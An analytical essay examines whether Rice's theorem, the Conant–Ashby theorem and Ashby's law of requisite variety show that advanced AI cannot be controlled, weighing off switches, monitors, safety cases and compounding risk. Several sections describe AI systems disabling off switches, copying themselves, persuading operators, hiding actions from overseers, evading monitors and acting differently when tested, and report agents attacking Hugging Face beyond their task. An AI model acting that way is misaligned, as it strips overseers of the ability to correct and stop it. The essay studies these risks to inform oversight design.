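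Yampolskiy arrives at the argument by reversing a claim about what AI systems must model. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, argue that an AI's utility function must be a model of people's ethical intuitions to avoid violating them. They derive this from the Conant–Ashby theorem, but a simpler argument is enough. Suppose two nurses each kill a patient by giving the wrong drug, one by mistake and the other on purpose. A utility function that scores only the result gives both cases the same score, although most people judge them differently, so it must misjudge at least one. Aliman and Kester therefore want the function to account for the action, the situation before it and the person judging.

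In their proposal, the AI models people. Yampolskiy replies that people have to control the AI, so they would have to model it.

### Adequate regulators and the off switch

A regulator can be good enough without being optimal. In the earlier example with three states, suppose that outcomes x and y are harmless and only z is a disaster. Action a leads only to x or y, so a regulator that always takes it avoids the disaster without looking at the state. Other regulators reach a lower entropy, so this one is not optimal and the theorem does not apply to it. Yampolskiy's later survey with Brcic, *Impossibility Results in AI*, notes that the theorem concerns optimal control, not sufficient control.

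Yampolskiy might reply that "good enough" is too low a standard for superintelligence, since he holds that there is "no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's existence is at stake. But a policy of always taking action a rules out z with certainty. People still cannot predict which of two harmless outcomes will occur, though they may not mind.

Even if we insist on an optimal regulator, it may not need to know anything about the system. Suppose the regulator has a fourth action, "off", which gives outcome x in every state:

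| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x | y | y |
| b | y | x | z |
| c | x | y | x |
| off | x | x | x |

A regulator that always chooses "off" always produces x, so the entropy is zero and the regulator is optimal. It also has no randomness, which makes it as simple as possible by the theorem's standard. Thirteen other policies, including (a, b, c), do equally well by that standard, but they all have to respond to the state, so the simplest optimal regulator by any ordinary standard is the one that always chooses "off". Its "model" of the system has only one element, because every state corresponds to the same action.

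The same would be true if the system had a million states, so the theorem sets no minimum on how complex a regulator or its model must be.

The off-switch example also shows that Yampolskiy's argument uses "model" in two senses. In the theorem's sense, a constant response counts as a model, so anyone with a working off switch can have a model of a superintelligence, which would make line 3 false. Yampolskiy presumably means that people cannot understand or predict a superintelligence in detail. That may well be true, but then line 1 would have to say that effective regulators need detailed understanding, which Conant and Ashby did not prove. Some later versions of the theorem use a richer sense of "model", but they also assume a more capable regulator, such as one that pursues many different goals near-optimally.

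Yampolskiy's definition of the control problem includes benefiting from the superintelligence, so people have to leave it on at least some of the time. The rule "switch it off when it starts to do harm" needs only two actions, so its model has two elements. The rule works only if people recognise the harm while there is still time to act.

### The law of requisite variety

The claim that overseers must be as complex as what they oversee comes from a different result, Ashby's law of requisite variety. "Variety" here means the number of different possibilities. The law compares the disturbances that may affect a system with the actions available to a regulator. Aliman and Kester quote Ashby's summary of it, "only variety can destroy variety". In its simplest form, the law has an important condition:

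Suppose that, for any fixed action, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then a regulator with r actions that faces d disturbances leaves at least d/r different outcomes.

For example, suppose the hand of a dial may start at any of the 12 hours. The regulator sees where it is and presses one of three buttons, which move the hand forward by 0, 4 or 8 hours. The starting positions are the disturbances, and the final positions are the outcomes. No button brings two different starting positions to the same final position, so the condition holds.

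1. The regulator's policy assigns one of the three buttons to each of the 12 starting positions.
2. At least one button must serve four or more positions. If each button served at most three, they would cover only nine.
3. By the condition, the four positions that share a button lead to four different final positions.

Therefore, no policy can leave fewer than four possible outcomes. A good policy reaches this limit by always bringing the hand to 12, 1, 2 or 3. The regulator would need 12 buttons to bring the hand to 12 every time.

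A reset button that moves the hand to 12 from anywhere would break the condition, because all 12 disturbances would lead to the same outcome whenever the regulator pressed it. An off switch breaks the condition in the same way, so the law does not imply that people need as many responses as a superintelligence has possible behaviours.

Many safety measures work like the reset button. One bolt can keep out burglars with a thousand different plans, and unplugging a computer's only network cable stops every message it might have sent through that cable. But the condition holds, at least roughly, in other tasks. For example, different mistakes in an AI system's answers usually need different corrections. The law therefore matters much more for people who want to steer everything an AI system does than for people who only want to be able to stop it.

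Even when the condition holds, the law is about how many responses a regulator has, not how intelligent it is. A person using a keyboard with 95 characters can type about 10¹⁹⁸ different 100-character instructions. People may have plenty of possible responses to an AI system and still not know which one would work.

Ashby connected the law with this problem of choosing. In a 1958 paper that Yampolskiy quotes at length, he treats an intelligence test as regulation, with the questions as disturbances and the possible answers as responses. He says such tests measure the "power of appropriate selection", which he argues cannot exceed the amount of information a person can process per second or per question. This supports a narrower argument for pessimism, that a person working alone cannot keep up with an AI system that makes millions of decisions a day if each needs its own correction.

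In the same paper, Ashby explains that error-controlled regulation can never be completely successful, because the regulator would then have no errors to respond to. The integrator in a cruise control can still remove a steady error, but only after the car has slowed down. People who learn about an AI system only from its mistakes can similarly improve their oversight, if they survive the early mistakes.

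*Impossibility Results in AI* lists the law as proved "under perfect information and infinite speed". A slow or poorly informed regulator may therefore do worse than the limit. Ashby still hoped that the law would lead scientists to new strategies for complex systems rather than discourage them. He compared it with the conservation of energy, which at first seemed only to rule out things like perpetual motion but became very useful to engineers.

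### Information and control

Yampolskiy also quotes a limit on how much a controller can achieve with the information it has. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), compare open-loop control, which acts without observing the system's state, with closed-loop control, which observes the state first. They measure uncertainty about the state by its entropy and prove that

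ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C).

Here ΔH(closed) is the reduction in entropy that a closed-loop controller achieves, and ΔH(open) is the largest reduction possible without observation. I(X; C) is the information, in bits, that the controller C gathers about the state X. Each bit of information can therefore reduce the entropy by at most one extra bit.

If the hand on the dial is equally likely to start at any hour, its position has an entropy of log₂ 12, or about 3.585, bits. Moving the hand forward by a fixed amount does not reduce this, so ΔH(open) is zero. The choice among three buttons can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits of information about the starting position. So at least 2 bits remain, the entropy of four equally likely positions. This agrees with the law of requisite variety.

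The reset button removes all 3.585 bits of entropy without any observation, so ΔH(open) is 3.585 and the inequality allows perfect control even when I(X; C) is zero.

Touchette and Lloyd point out this exception themselves. In their example, a system is in state 0 or state 1, and a controller can leave it alone or flip it. The controller has to observe the state to be sure that the system ends in 0. If the two states are equally likely and its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, 0.469 bits of the original 1 bit of entropy remain. But the controller would need no information if it had an action that sent both states to 0. Their longer 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, likens open-loop control to "a throttle or a hand brake", which acts the same way whatever the state of the system.

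### Limiting what a general intelligence can do

Yampolskiy has another argument based on variety. He reasons that a superintelligence faces almost endless possibilities in the real world, so it needs to create new knowledge to have enough responses to act safely. He concludes that people cannot control such a system, because its creative outputs "can't be limited while maintaining necessary requisite variety".

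The law of requisite variety does not support this conclusion. It sets a minimum number of responses under its condition, but it does not require a system to keep every response it could produce. Twelve buttons are enough to bring the hand of the dial to 12 from any position, so a regulator with more can lose the extra ones without doing any worse. Similarly, if people prevent an AI system from ever outputting X, it could still output infinitely many other things.

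Whether a limit does damage depends on which responses it removes. A doctor who may not prescribe cyanide can still treat all her patients, but if she may not prescribe any strong painkiller, she may have nothing suitable for some of them. People would have to find limits for an AI system that exclude harmful outputs but leave an acceptable response to each situation. This may be very difficult, especially when nobody can define harm exactly, but Ashby's law does not show that it is impossible.

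### What overseers would have to model

Yampolskiy begins his discussion of control theory with two standard concepts. A system is controllable if a control signal can move it into any of its possible configurations, and observable if its outputs reveal its internal state. He notes that even fairly simple systems may lack these properties. But people can often control a system well enough for their purposes without them. Passengers in a lift cannot stop it at a precise point between floors and do not know how much current its motor is using, but they can choose a floor and press the emergency stop.

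How much overseers need to know depends on what they want to achieve. An arbiter at a chess tournament cannot predict the moves of a program that plays far better than she does. She can still enforce the rules and the time limit, because she needs to know only the state of the game and the clock. She would need to understand much more about how the program plays to beat it.

The same is true of requirements for AI systems. Engineers can check that a system sends nothing over a network cable by monitoring the cable, without understanding the system. But checking that it never misleads anyone may require knowing what information it has and what its readers will believe. Line 3 of the argument is much more plausible for the second requirement. Yampolskiy's passage does not distinguish between such cases.

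The regulator also does not have to be a person. Yampolskiy argues that control theory applies directly to superintelligence because engineers can redesign any controlled system to have a separate regulator and decision-making component, but that regulator could be a machine. A household that sets a thermostat to 20 degrees makes one decision, after which the thermostat may switch the heater on and off thousands of times. The household never has to work out the right response to each change in temperature.

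People would then need good reason to trust the machine that regulates the AI. As with a tower of supervisors, that trust is easier to justify if the machine is a small, fixed program that engineers can verify.

Another possibility is to make the regulator part of the AI's own design. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who accept that controlling a much more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape. But they point out that people have an advantage because they design the system, including its goals and how it pursues them. An AI whose only goal was to help people achieve theirs would not be a threat merely because it was more intelligent. Aliman and Kester's proposal is similar, since it would require the AI to model people's values without requiring people to model the AI's plans.

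This approach depends on solving both outer and inner alignment. Yampolskiy also argues that people are neither safe nor in control as long as a superintelligence's values differ from theirs. An AI with good values would still leave people without control if it overruled them for their own benefit. A built-in regulator preserves control only if people can still change its goal, as they can with a thermostat's dial.

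### If the AI can disable the switch

In the table so far, the off switch always works. A pessimist can reply that a capable AI might disable it. We can add this possibility as a fourth state, in which the AI has disabled the switch and every action leads to the disaster z. Even a regulator with a perfect model of the AI would fail in that state. Better knowledge could help only beforehand, if it led people to switch the AI off while they still could.

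An AI system might get around the switch by copying itself to other computers or persuading its operators to leave it on. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that measures such as restricted environments, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires are "at best temporary" protection against a superintelligence, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Such agreement may be a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the protection would be temporary.

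The switch could also work perfectly and still be useless. Yampolskiy quotes Theodore Kaczynski's anti-technology manifesto, which warns that society might become so dependent on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". In the table, "off" would then lead to disaster in every state.

A capable agent might instead create more disturbances than its overseers can handle. If the dial had 1,200 positions and the regulator had 12 buttons that each moved the hand by a fixed amount, at least 100 outcomes would remain. Touchette and Lloyd show that the problem can also grow over time. In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow at each step. If they double each time and no available action prevents this, a controller must gather at least one bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing, or a thousand bits a second for a system that takes a thousand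 steps a second. This suggests one way a very fast AI system could overwhelm human overseers if they had no action that stopped all its activities at once.

The agent might also adapt to its overseers. The Conant–Ashby theorem assumes that each state has a fixed probability, although Conant and Ashby allow the probabilities to change slowly if the regulator's model changes with them. Touchette and Lloyd also assume fixed probabilities in proving that a controller unable to observe the state gains nothing by choosing its action at random.

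Choosing at random can help a controller whose opponent anticipates its choices. Suppose an AI system keeps two logs and its overseers have time to read only one each day. If they choose by a fixed rule that the AI has learned, it can hide every harmful action in the other log. If they toss a coin and the AI cannot predict the result, they will read the log that contains the harmful action about half the time.

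Whether an AI system could disable its off switch depends on its abilities and on how well engineers protect the switch. A system confined to one computer with a manual circuit breaker has fewer opportunities to do so than one with copies in many data centres. The pessimist's reply is therefore a claim about what AI systems will be able to do, not part of the Conant–Ashby theorem. If a superintelligence could defeat every means of stopping or restraining it, people would be unable to control it whether or not they could model it.

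## The step from "no guarantee" to "no control"

Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a guarantee, because it shows that no algorithm can judge every program correctly. To conclude that people cannot control advanced AI, a writer must also assume that control without a guarantee is either not control or not enough to keep people safe. Some writers define control as requiring certainty. Others argue that no risk, however small, is acceptable when humanity could die out.

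### Control defined as certainty

*The Impossibility of AI Containment* (Haider, 2024) defines complete control as the ability to fully predict an AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider argues that nobody can have such control over a superintelligence. The reasons given include the halting-problem argument of Alfonseca and colleagues, the lack of a moral code that covers every case, and that an AI may have reasons to resist being switched off.

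The definition combines two abilities, but people can have one without the other. A person can't predict how a fair die will land but can be sure that it won't show a seven. Similarly, an AI system with an output filter may be quite unpredictable and still never output X. A proof that people cannot fully predict an AI therefore rules out complete control in Haider's sense without showing that the AI is unsafe.

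Haider also relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic related to Gödel's. A hypothetical program, Deep Thought 1, acts only when it can prove that the action will have good consequences. It could build a successor, Deep Thought 2, that follows the same rule. One argument for doing so is that whatever the successor does will be good, because the successor will have proved it. But this assumes that everything the proof system proves is true, and Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system of the usual kind can prove this about itself. Haider concludes that people can verify the safety of such systems only with some probability, so no containment is foolproof.

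Löb's theorem rules out this way of trusting a successor, but Deep Thought 1 could still rely on a fixed output filter, because a proof about the filter would not require the proof system to establish its own soundness.

Haider claims in the abstract to "prove the impossibility of AI containment", but does not conclude that people would have no control. Like Alfonseca and colleagues, Haider accepts a small error rate, and recommends devoting money and computing power to detecting unexpected behaviour and limiting the damage. Drivers also lack complete control of their cars in Haider's sense, since a tyre may burst, but we still distinguish a driver who is in control from one who is skidding.

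### The "Disobey!" paradox

Yampolskiy tries to show that people cannot have both safety and control "with 100% certainty" under any of his four kinds of control. For explicit control, in which the AI follows orders literally, he imagines a user ordering it to "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order, so Yampolskiy concludes that it is uncontrolled either way. He compares the order to the sentence "This sentence is false" and to the statement Gödel used in his incompleteness proof.

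The paradox shows that no system can carry out every order that somebody can put into words. The same is true of soldiers, and an officer who shouts "Disobey this order!" learns nothing about whether they would cease fire if told to. Yampolskiy distinguishes "Disobey!" from orders that are merely impossible to fulfil, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", but the difference hardly matters for control, because an AI could answer "I can't do that" to both and still stop whenever somebody told it to.

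Designers can also leave paradoxical orders out of the language a system accepts. A lift, for example, follows orders literally but has no button that means "disobey". Haider, who repeats the paradox, illustrates explicit control with a program that removes social media posts containing certain keywords. The paradox does not affect this program, which would search a post that reads "Disobey this order" for keywords rather than treat it as an order.

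Yampolskiy makes a different argument against delegated control. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people would not be us, so the AI would serve somebody else's wishes. He regards implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control, but he grants that a system somewhere between the extremes could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk". The disagreement is therefore about whether people should accept a limited risk.

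### Partial safety and extinction

Yampolskiy rejects anything less than guaranteed safety, at least for superintelligence. He writes that AI which is "not 100% Safe" is not safe enough where humanity's existence is at stake, so he denies that partial safety exists. He expects the public to reject even machines that make fewer mistakes than people do. He also argues that researchers should study the worst case, as cryptographers do, and that people will get only one chance to solve it.

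The usual objection is that the same standard would make people, aircraft and ordinary software uncontrollable, since nobody can guarantee that any of them will never fail. This is a good objection to defining control as certainty, but it is weaker against Yampolskiy's argument from the stakes, because investigators can learn from an air crash and prevent the next one, while human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

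This is a strong reason to demand a far lower risk than people accept from aircraft, but it doesn't show that the risk must be zero. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people is an expected loss of about 8,000 lives, even if we ignore future generations. That may be reason enough to abandon a project, but people can weigh it against other dangers. Doing without advanced AI also carries some risk of extinction, for example from a pandemic that AI might have helped to stop. If every risk above zero is equally unacceptable, then so is every option, and the standard can't help anyone choose.

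Yampolskiy also argues that the risk is far higher than one in a million. Without an effective safety programme, he writes, people will get only misaligned AI. If he is right, they have good reason not to build superintelligence, whether or not partial safety is possible. But his claim is an estimate of the risk, and neither Rice's theorem nor the Conant–Ashby theorem supports it.

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's more demanding standard for an impossibility proof. One such proof would have to show that an AI cannot keep its goals knowably stable with "bounded low cumulative failure probability over many rounds of self-modification". A proof from Rice's theorem does not show this, because it rules out only a method that is certain to work, not one with a low total risk of failure.

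### Repeated exposure

A low risk per decision can still add up to a high total risk. If each decision has a chance p of failing and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each decision has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% over a million decisions and 99.995% over ten million. To keep it below 1% over a million decisions, engineers would have to reduce the chance of failure per decision to about one in 100 million.

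The formula assumes that decisions fail independently, meaning that one failure does not change the chance of another, and that every decision has the same chance of failing. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI systems, because copies of one model share the same weights and so the same flaws. In an extreme case, a model might have a one-in-a-million chance of containing a flaw that makes every decision fail, and no decision would fail without it. The chance of at least one failure in a million decisions would then be only one in a million, but if the flaw were present, all million would fail. The average number of failures would be one, the same as if each decision had an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing. Independent failures are worse if any single one could be fatal, while a shared flaw is worse if people can cope with single failures but not with a million at once.

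AI agents can also influence one another. In July 2026 agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside its intended task but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Attackers also undermine the calculation, because if one phrasing in a million makes a model misbehave, they can search for it, use it every time and share it.

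If failures are not independent, the total chance of failure can differ greatly from the formula's result, but it can never exceed n times p. If p is one in 100 million, the chance of at least one failure in a million decisions is at most 1%. The difficulty is showing that p is that low under the conditions in which people use the system.

Großmann argues from repeated exposure that near-perfect alignment may not be enough. One failure can also cause others, he says, for instance if an AI system copies itself to other computers. If each failure causes half a further failure on average, one initial failure leads to an expected total of two, including itself (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). If each causes one and a half more, the expected number keeps growing until somebody intervenes or the opportunities run out. He also warns that competition may favour systems whose behaviour helps them persist at the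 expense of alignment.

Repeated exposure makes catastrophe almost certain in the long run only if the yearly risk does not fall fast enough. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a century is about 63%. If it starts at 1% and people halve it every year by making systems safer, the total chance never exceeds 2%, however long they use the technology.

Rice's theorem does not give a value of p for any of these calculations. People will only ever build finitely many AI systems, and no question about a finite list is undecidable, so the theorem is compatible both with a verifier that judges all of them correctly and with one that gets nearly all of them wrong. The Conant–Ashby theorem does not give failure rates either, because it does not specify how much worse a suboptimal regulator performs.

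### Catching failures in time

A dangerous decision does not have to lead to disaster. Suppose a system makes one dangerous decision in a million, and a monitor catches 99.9% of these before they do harm. Over a million decisions, the system has about a 63% chance of making at least one dangerous decision, but the chance that one gets past the monitor is only about 0.1%.

The 99.9% figure has to hold for the failures that actually occur. It would be useless if a system misbehaved only when the monitor was unlikely to notice. Großmann cites studies that found monitoring less reliable when AI agents knew they were being watched, and others in which agents hid their coordination in innocent-looking messages. Training a model to satisfy a monitor that reads its written reasoning can also teach it to hide what it is doing.

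OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or alert staff. Three layers that each miss 1% of dangerous actions would together miss one in a million if their failures were independent. If the same trick defeated all three, they would miss one in a hundred, no better than a single layer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) alone. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the sandbox.

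This kind of correction works only if people survive the first failure and can still intervene. The Hugging Face attack is evidence for both sides, since the isolation failed but OpenAI could still change its systems afterwards. A pessimist could accept all of this and still expect a superintelligence to leave no chance to fix anything.

### Safety cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries usually argue that a system's risk is acceptably low, not zero. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly uses "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk". Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, writing for the UK AI Security Institute, explain how such arguments can help developers decide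 whether a system meets the thresholds in their safety policies.

AI developers have adopted this standard partly because they doubt a guarantee is achievable. In 2024 the AI developer Anthropic wrote that it is "probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee the real-world safety of an AI system". It still thought a safety case should give a clear argument that others can check and, ideally, an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

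On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

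Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case and any of them could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), in The Indian Express, notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. By November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure whether the September plan would be enough, but thought full implementation would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice.

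The risk estimate in a safety case is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose developers estimate the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that their argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the real chance is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, or ten thousand times their estimate. Developers therefore need strong evidence that their argument is sound before they can claim an extremely low risk, and this evidence is hard to get for a technology that changes with every new model.

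### When a guarantee would not be enough

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann uses "not solvable" to mean that nobody can generally guarantee alignment across the open-ended conditions in which people use AI. This conclusion is more limited than the title, which sounds like a claim that control is impossible. He accepts that developers may solve narrow, well-specified problems under restricted conditions, and he still calls alignment "an important form of risk control".

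He also argues that people's values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI, so a guarantee would have no fixed target. Even a system that met its target perfectly could contribute to harm. In one of his examples, police patrol the areas where software predicts crime and so observe more crime there, which leads the software to send still more police, even if it processes every report correctly. In another, AI makes it so easy to submit comments and applications that public offices cannot keep up, although each submission is permissible.

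According to the Greek news site InfoCom (*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026), OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability, and they think society should decide how far AI should surpass people.

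If Großmann, Altman and Brockman are right, a guarantee that each AI system is aligned would not be enough for control. Großmann therefore recommends continuous monitoring and institutions that can recover from harm, instead of a one-time certificate for developers. He does not claim or show that these measures would be enough for a superintelligence.

### Evidence about the size of the risk

Whether people can do without a guarantee depends on how often AI systems fail, how often people catch the failures, and whether they can undo the damage. Testing can provide some of this information. If a system makes three million independent decisions under realistic conditions without a dangerous failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its rate of such failures is below one in a million. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 100 million, they would need 300 million such decisions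 without a dangerous failure.

These numbers mean little if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Großmann cites an experiment in which models refused harmful requests more often on safety tests after researchers trained them on texts describing evaluation procedures. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting limits beyond which training must stop. Low measured failure rates would be more credible with evidence that models behave the same way whether or not they detect a test.

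Researchers could also measure how often different safeguards fail on the same attack, and whether this changes as models improve. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and therefore wants the requirements for the first capability level to focus on monitoring. If this trend continued despite serious efforts to reverse it, that would support the view that imperfect control will not be enough. The claim that the risk is bounded would be easier to defend if monitoring improved faster than the models' ability to evade it.

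A theorem could bear on the premise too, if it set a minimum failure rate for the systems developers actually train, or showed that no feasible combination of safeguards can keep total risk below a given level. Such a theorem would need assumptions about how developers train those systems and what the systems can do. Rice's theorem and the Conant–Ashby theorem make no such assumptions.

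## Telling a theorem, a corollary and an analogy apart

Writers on AI use Rice's theorem and the Conant–Ashby theorem in four ways, and how much a theorem supports their conclusion depends on how they use it.

- They may state the theorem itself, as in "No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever output X."
- They may derive a corollary under a stated modelling assumption. Suppose a company runs whatever programs its customers send, and assume that its computers have unlimited memory. Then no algorithm can tell the company, for every program it might receive, whether the program will output X.
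- They may draw an analogy, in which the theorem's objects only resemble the AI case. Someone might say that a parliament cannot foresee what every AI company will do, just as no algorithm can foresee what every program will do. This may be true, but a parliament is not an algorithm, so the theorem does not prove it.
- They may give a bare citation, with no derivation, as in "Rice's theorem shows that people cannot control AI."

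Four checks help a reader tell these apart:

1. Name the objects. Rice's theorem is about programs and the functions they compute. The Conant–Ashby theorem is about states, actions and outcomes. An argument about anything else is at best an analogy until its author explains how to describe one as the other.
2. Check the hypotheses. Rice's theorem needs a non-trivial semantic property and programs with unlimited memory. The Conant–Ashby theorem needs a regulator that sees the exact state, and a state and action that together fix the outcome.
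3. Check the quantifier. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that is right about every program, and the Conant–Ashby theorem describes only the simplest of the optimal regulators.
4. Name the bridging premise, which is whatever one must add before the conclusion follows. If the author states it and the conclusion does follow, the result is a corollary, and the remaining question is whether the premise is true.

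These labels describe the kind of support given for a conclusion, not whether the conclusion is true. A claim supported only by a citation of a theorem becomes a corollary if somebody supplies the missing steps from the theorem to the claim.

*The Two Boundaries* (2026), a paper on AI governance, derives a corollary by applying Rice's theorem wherever the governed programs are Turing-complete and the rule they must follow is a non-trivial semantic property. It claims that almost every AI system now in use meets the first condition, because developers write agents in languages such as Python. But developers can also write simple calculators in Python, so the language alone doesn't show that a particular program is hard to check. The corollary holds for a supervisor who must judge, by behaviour alone, any program that could be written in the language. Someone supervising agents that write and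 run their own code is roughly in that position, but someone checking one particular agent is not. The paper recommends structural limits as the foundation, with filters and classifiers as further layers, and accepts that such layers can make systems safe enough for many uses.

The second check can change what a theorem implies. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) is about observers inside a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points. It notes that the Conant–Ashby theorem assumes deterministic mappings and perfect knowledge of the state, and that agents with memory and a partial view of their surroundings don't meet these assumptions, so it uses the version by Virgo and colleagues. That version shows only that an outside observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs, not that the agent has a model inside it.

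Writers on consciousness also misuse the Conant–Ashby theorem. Some argue that any system that regulates its environment well must contain a model, and that containing a model is enough for some form of experience. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) answers that the theorem is about control systems and gives no sufficient condition for consciousness, since nobody thinks a thermostat is conscious. The paper is right that the argument needs another premise to get from control to consciousness. But it accepts, without checking, that every good regulator must contain a model, which Conant and Ashby did not prove.

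### The survey of impossibility results

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey sorts impossibility results into five categories by the mechanism behind them: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. Rice's theorem is in the deduction category, and the Conant–Ashby theorem is in a different one.

Of the two theorems, only Rice's is an impossibility result. The Conant–Ashby theorem describes the form that certain regulators take. To derive an impossibility from it, a writer has to add the premise that someone cannot build or become a regulator of that form.

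The survey's table lists proved theorems alongside claims about AI that depend on further assumptions. For example, it lists "uncontainability" as a corollary of Rice's theorem. The entry omits that Alfonseca and colleagues argued from the halting problem instead and needed a further premise to reach containment, and that Fox disputes that containment is a semantic property.

Elsewhere, Brcic and Yampolskiy caution that some of the theorems are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit their use. They conclude that deductive impossibilities rule out 100% guarantees of security. This claim is much weaker than saying that people cannot control AI, and it is close to what Rice's theorem supports. They also list controllability among the subjects that need further investigation, so they do not treat the survey as settling it.

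### Citing both theorems at once

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum cites Rice's theorem, the Conant–Ashby theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem together as proof that absolute control and universal verification of general-purpose AI are impossible. It does not specify which theorem supports which claim, so each claim needs checking separately.

Rice's theorem rules out universal verification, if that means a correct verdict on every program with unlimited memory, but neither theorem rules out absolute control. In the earlier three-state example, a regulator that always took action a prevented the disaster with certainty, without observing the state.

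The post also claims that an effective safety check must be as complex as the system it oversees. The Conant–Ashby theorem does not imply this, because even a single fixed response qualifies as a model under the theorem. The law of requisite variety does not imply it either, since it relates only the number of responses to the number of disturbances, and it applies only when its condition holds. For example, an output filter that replaces X with "ok" is equally short whether the program it checks has ten lines or a million.

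Melo and colleagues, whom the post cites, make a similar claim about finite machines. They write that establishing a property of any finite computer would require a much larger computer, which would in turn require a still larger one, and so on without end. But a computer with roughly twice the memory is enough to determine whether a program halts on a computer with n bits of memory and no further input. It can run the program and count its steps up to 2ⁿ, using n bits to copy the first computer's memory and about n more for the counter. The main obstacle to trying every case is the time it takes.

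The post accurately cites Melo and colleagues for the claim that no universal algorithm can guarantee safe behaviour, but then concludes that provable safety for general-purpose AI is computationally impossible. Melo and colleagues reject that inference, writing that undecidability "does not represent an impossibility to building guaranteed aligned AI models". They describe an infinite set of systems that are aligned by construction. They do not show that any general-purpose AI belongs to this set, so the post could have argued that none does, but it doesn't mention the set.

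The post's practical advice includes layered defences, budgets for the remaining risk and formally verified subsystems. None of this depends on the theorems, and the advice to verify subsystems would make no sense if Rice's theorem prevented people from verifying particular programs. The post also gives reasons for concern that are independent of the theorems, such as hidden hardware faults and attacks that tamper with a little of a model's training data.

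Another post on the same forum cites Rice's theorem to support the premise that no general static property can guarantee that a self-modifying program avoids prohibited outcomes. This confuses having a property with deciding whether a program has it. Rice's theorem concerns only whether an algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given semantic property. Sending every output through a filter that the program cannot alter is a static property, and any program that does this avoids the outputs that the filter blocks.

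*Why humans won't control superhuman AIs*, another forum post, fairly describes Rice's theorem as ruling out a general method. A few sentences later it says there is no absolute way to certify an AI system as safe. It gives no argument for moving from a claim about all programs to a claim about any one system.

It adds computational irreducibility, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea that the quickest way to find out what many systems will do is to run them step by step. This limits prediction of the details, but some facts may still be easy to establish. Suppose a grid of black and white cells changes by a fixed rule, and nobody can predict the pattern after a million steps without computing them all. If the rule only produces black or white, we still know that no cell will be red.

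According to the post, all these limits apply to people as well, and societies rely on parenting and education instead of predicting what each brain will do. This weakens the argument for the claim in the post's title. If people can influence one another well enough without a general method of prediction, the lack of such a method does not by itself show that they will be unable to control AI. Whether AI is harder to control then depends on how AI systems differ from people.

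In their summary of Yampolskiy's paper, posted on the forum LessWrong, von Wendt and Ellen reduce both arguments to a few sentences. For the Conant–Ashby theorem, they quote the theorem's title and add that people cannot model superintelligent systems. For Rice's theorem, they call the safety of an artificial general intelligence "the most non-trivial property possible" and say it is therefore obvious that people cannot automatically test candidate systems for it.

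In Rice's theorem, a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The term has no degrees, so "outputs at least one word" is as non-trivial as safety. The summary uses "non-trivial" in its everyday sense of important or difficult. It also shifts from arbitrary programs to the candidates that developers would want to test.

The summary later gives a neural network as an example of something that is not algorithmic, and says that people by definition do not control such a system. But a neural network running on a computer is an algorithm. If it were not, Rice's theorem would not apply to it, so the two arguments cannot both hold for the same system.

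### Ellen and Landry on the limits of control

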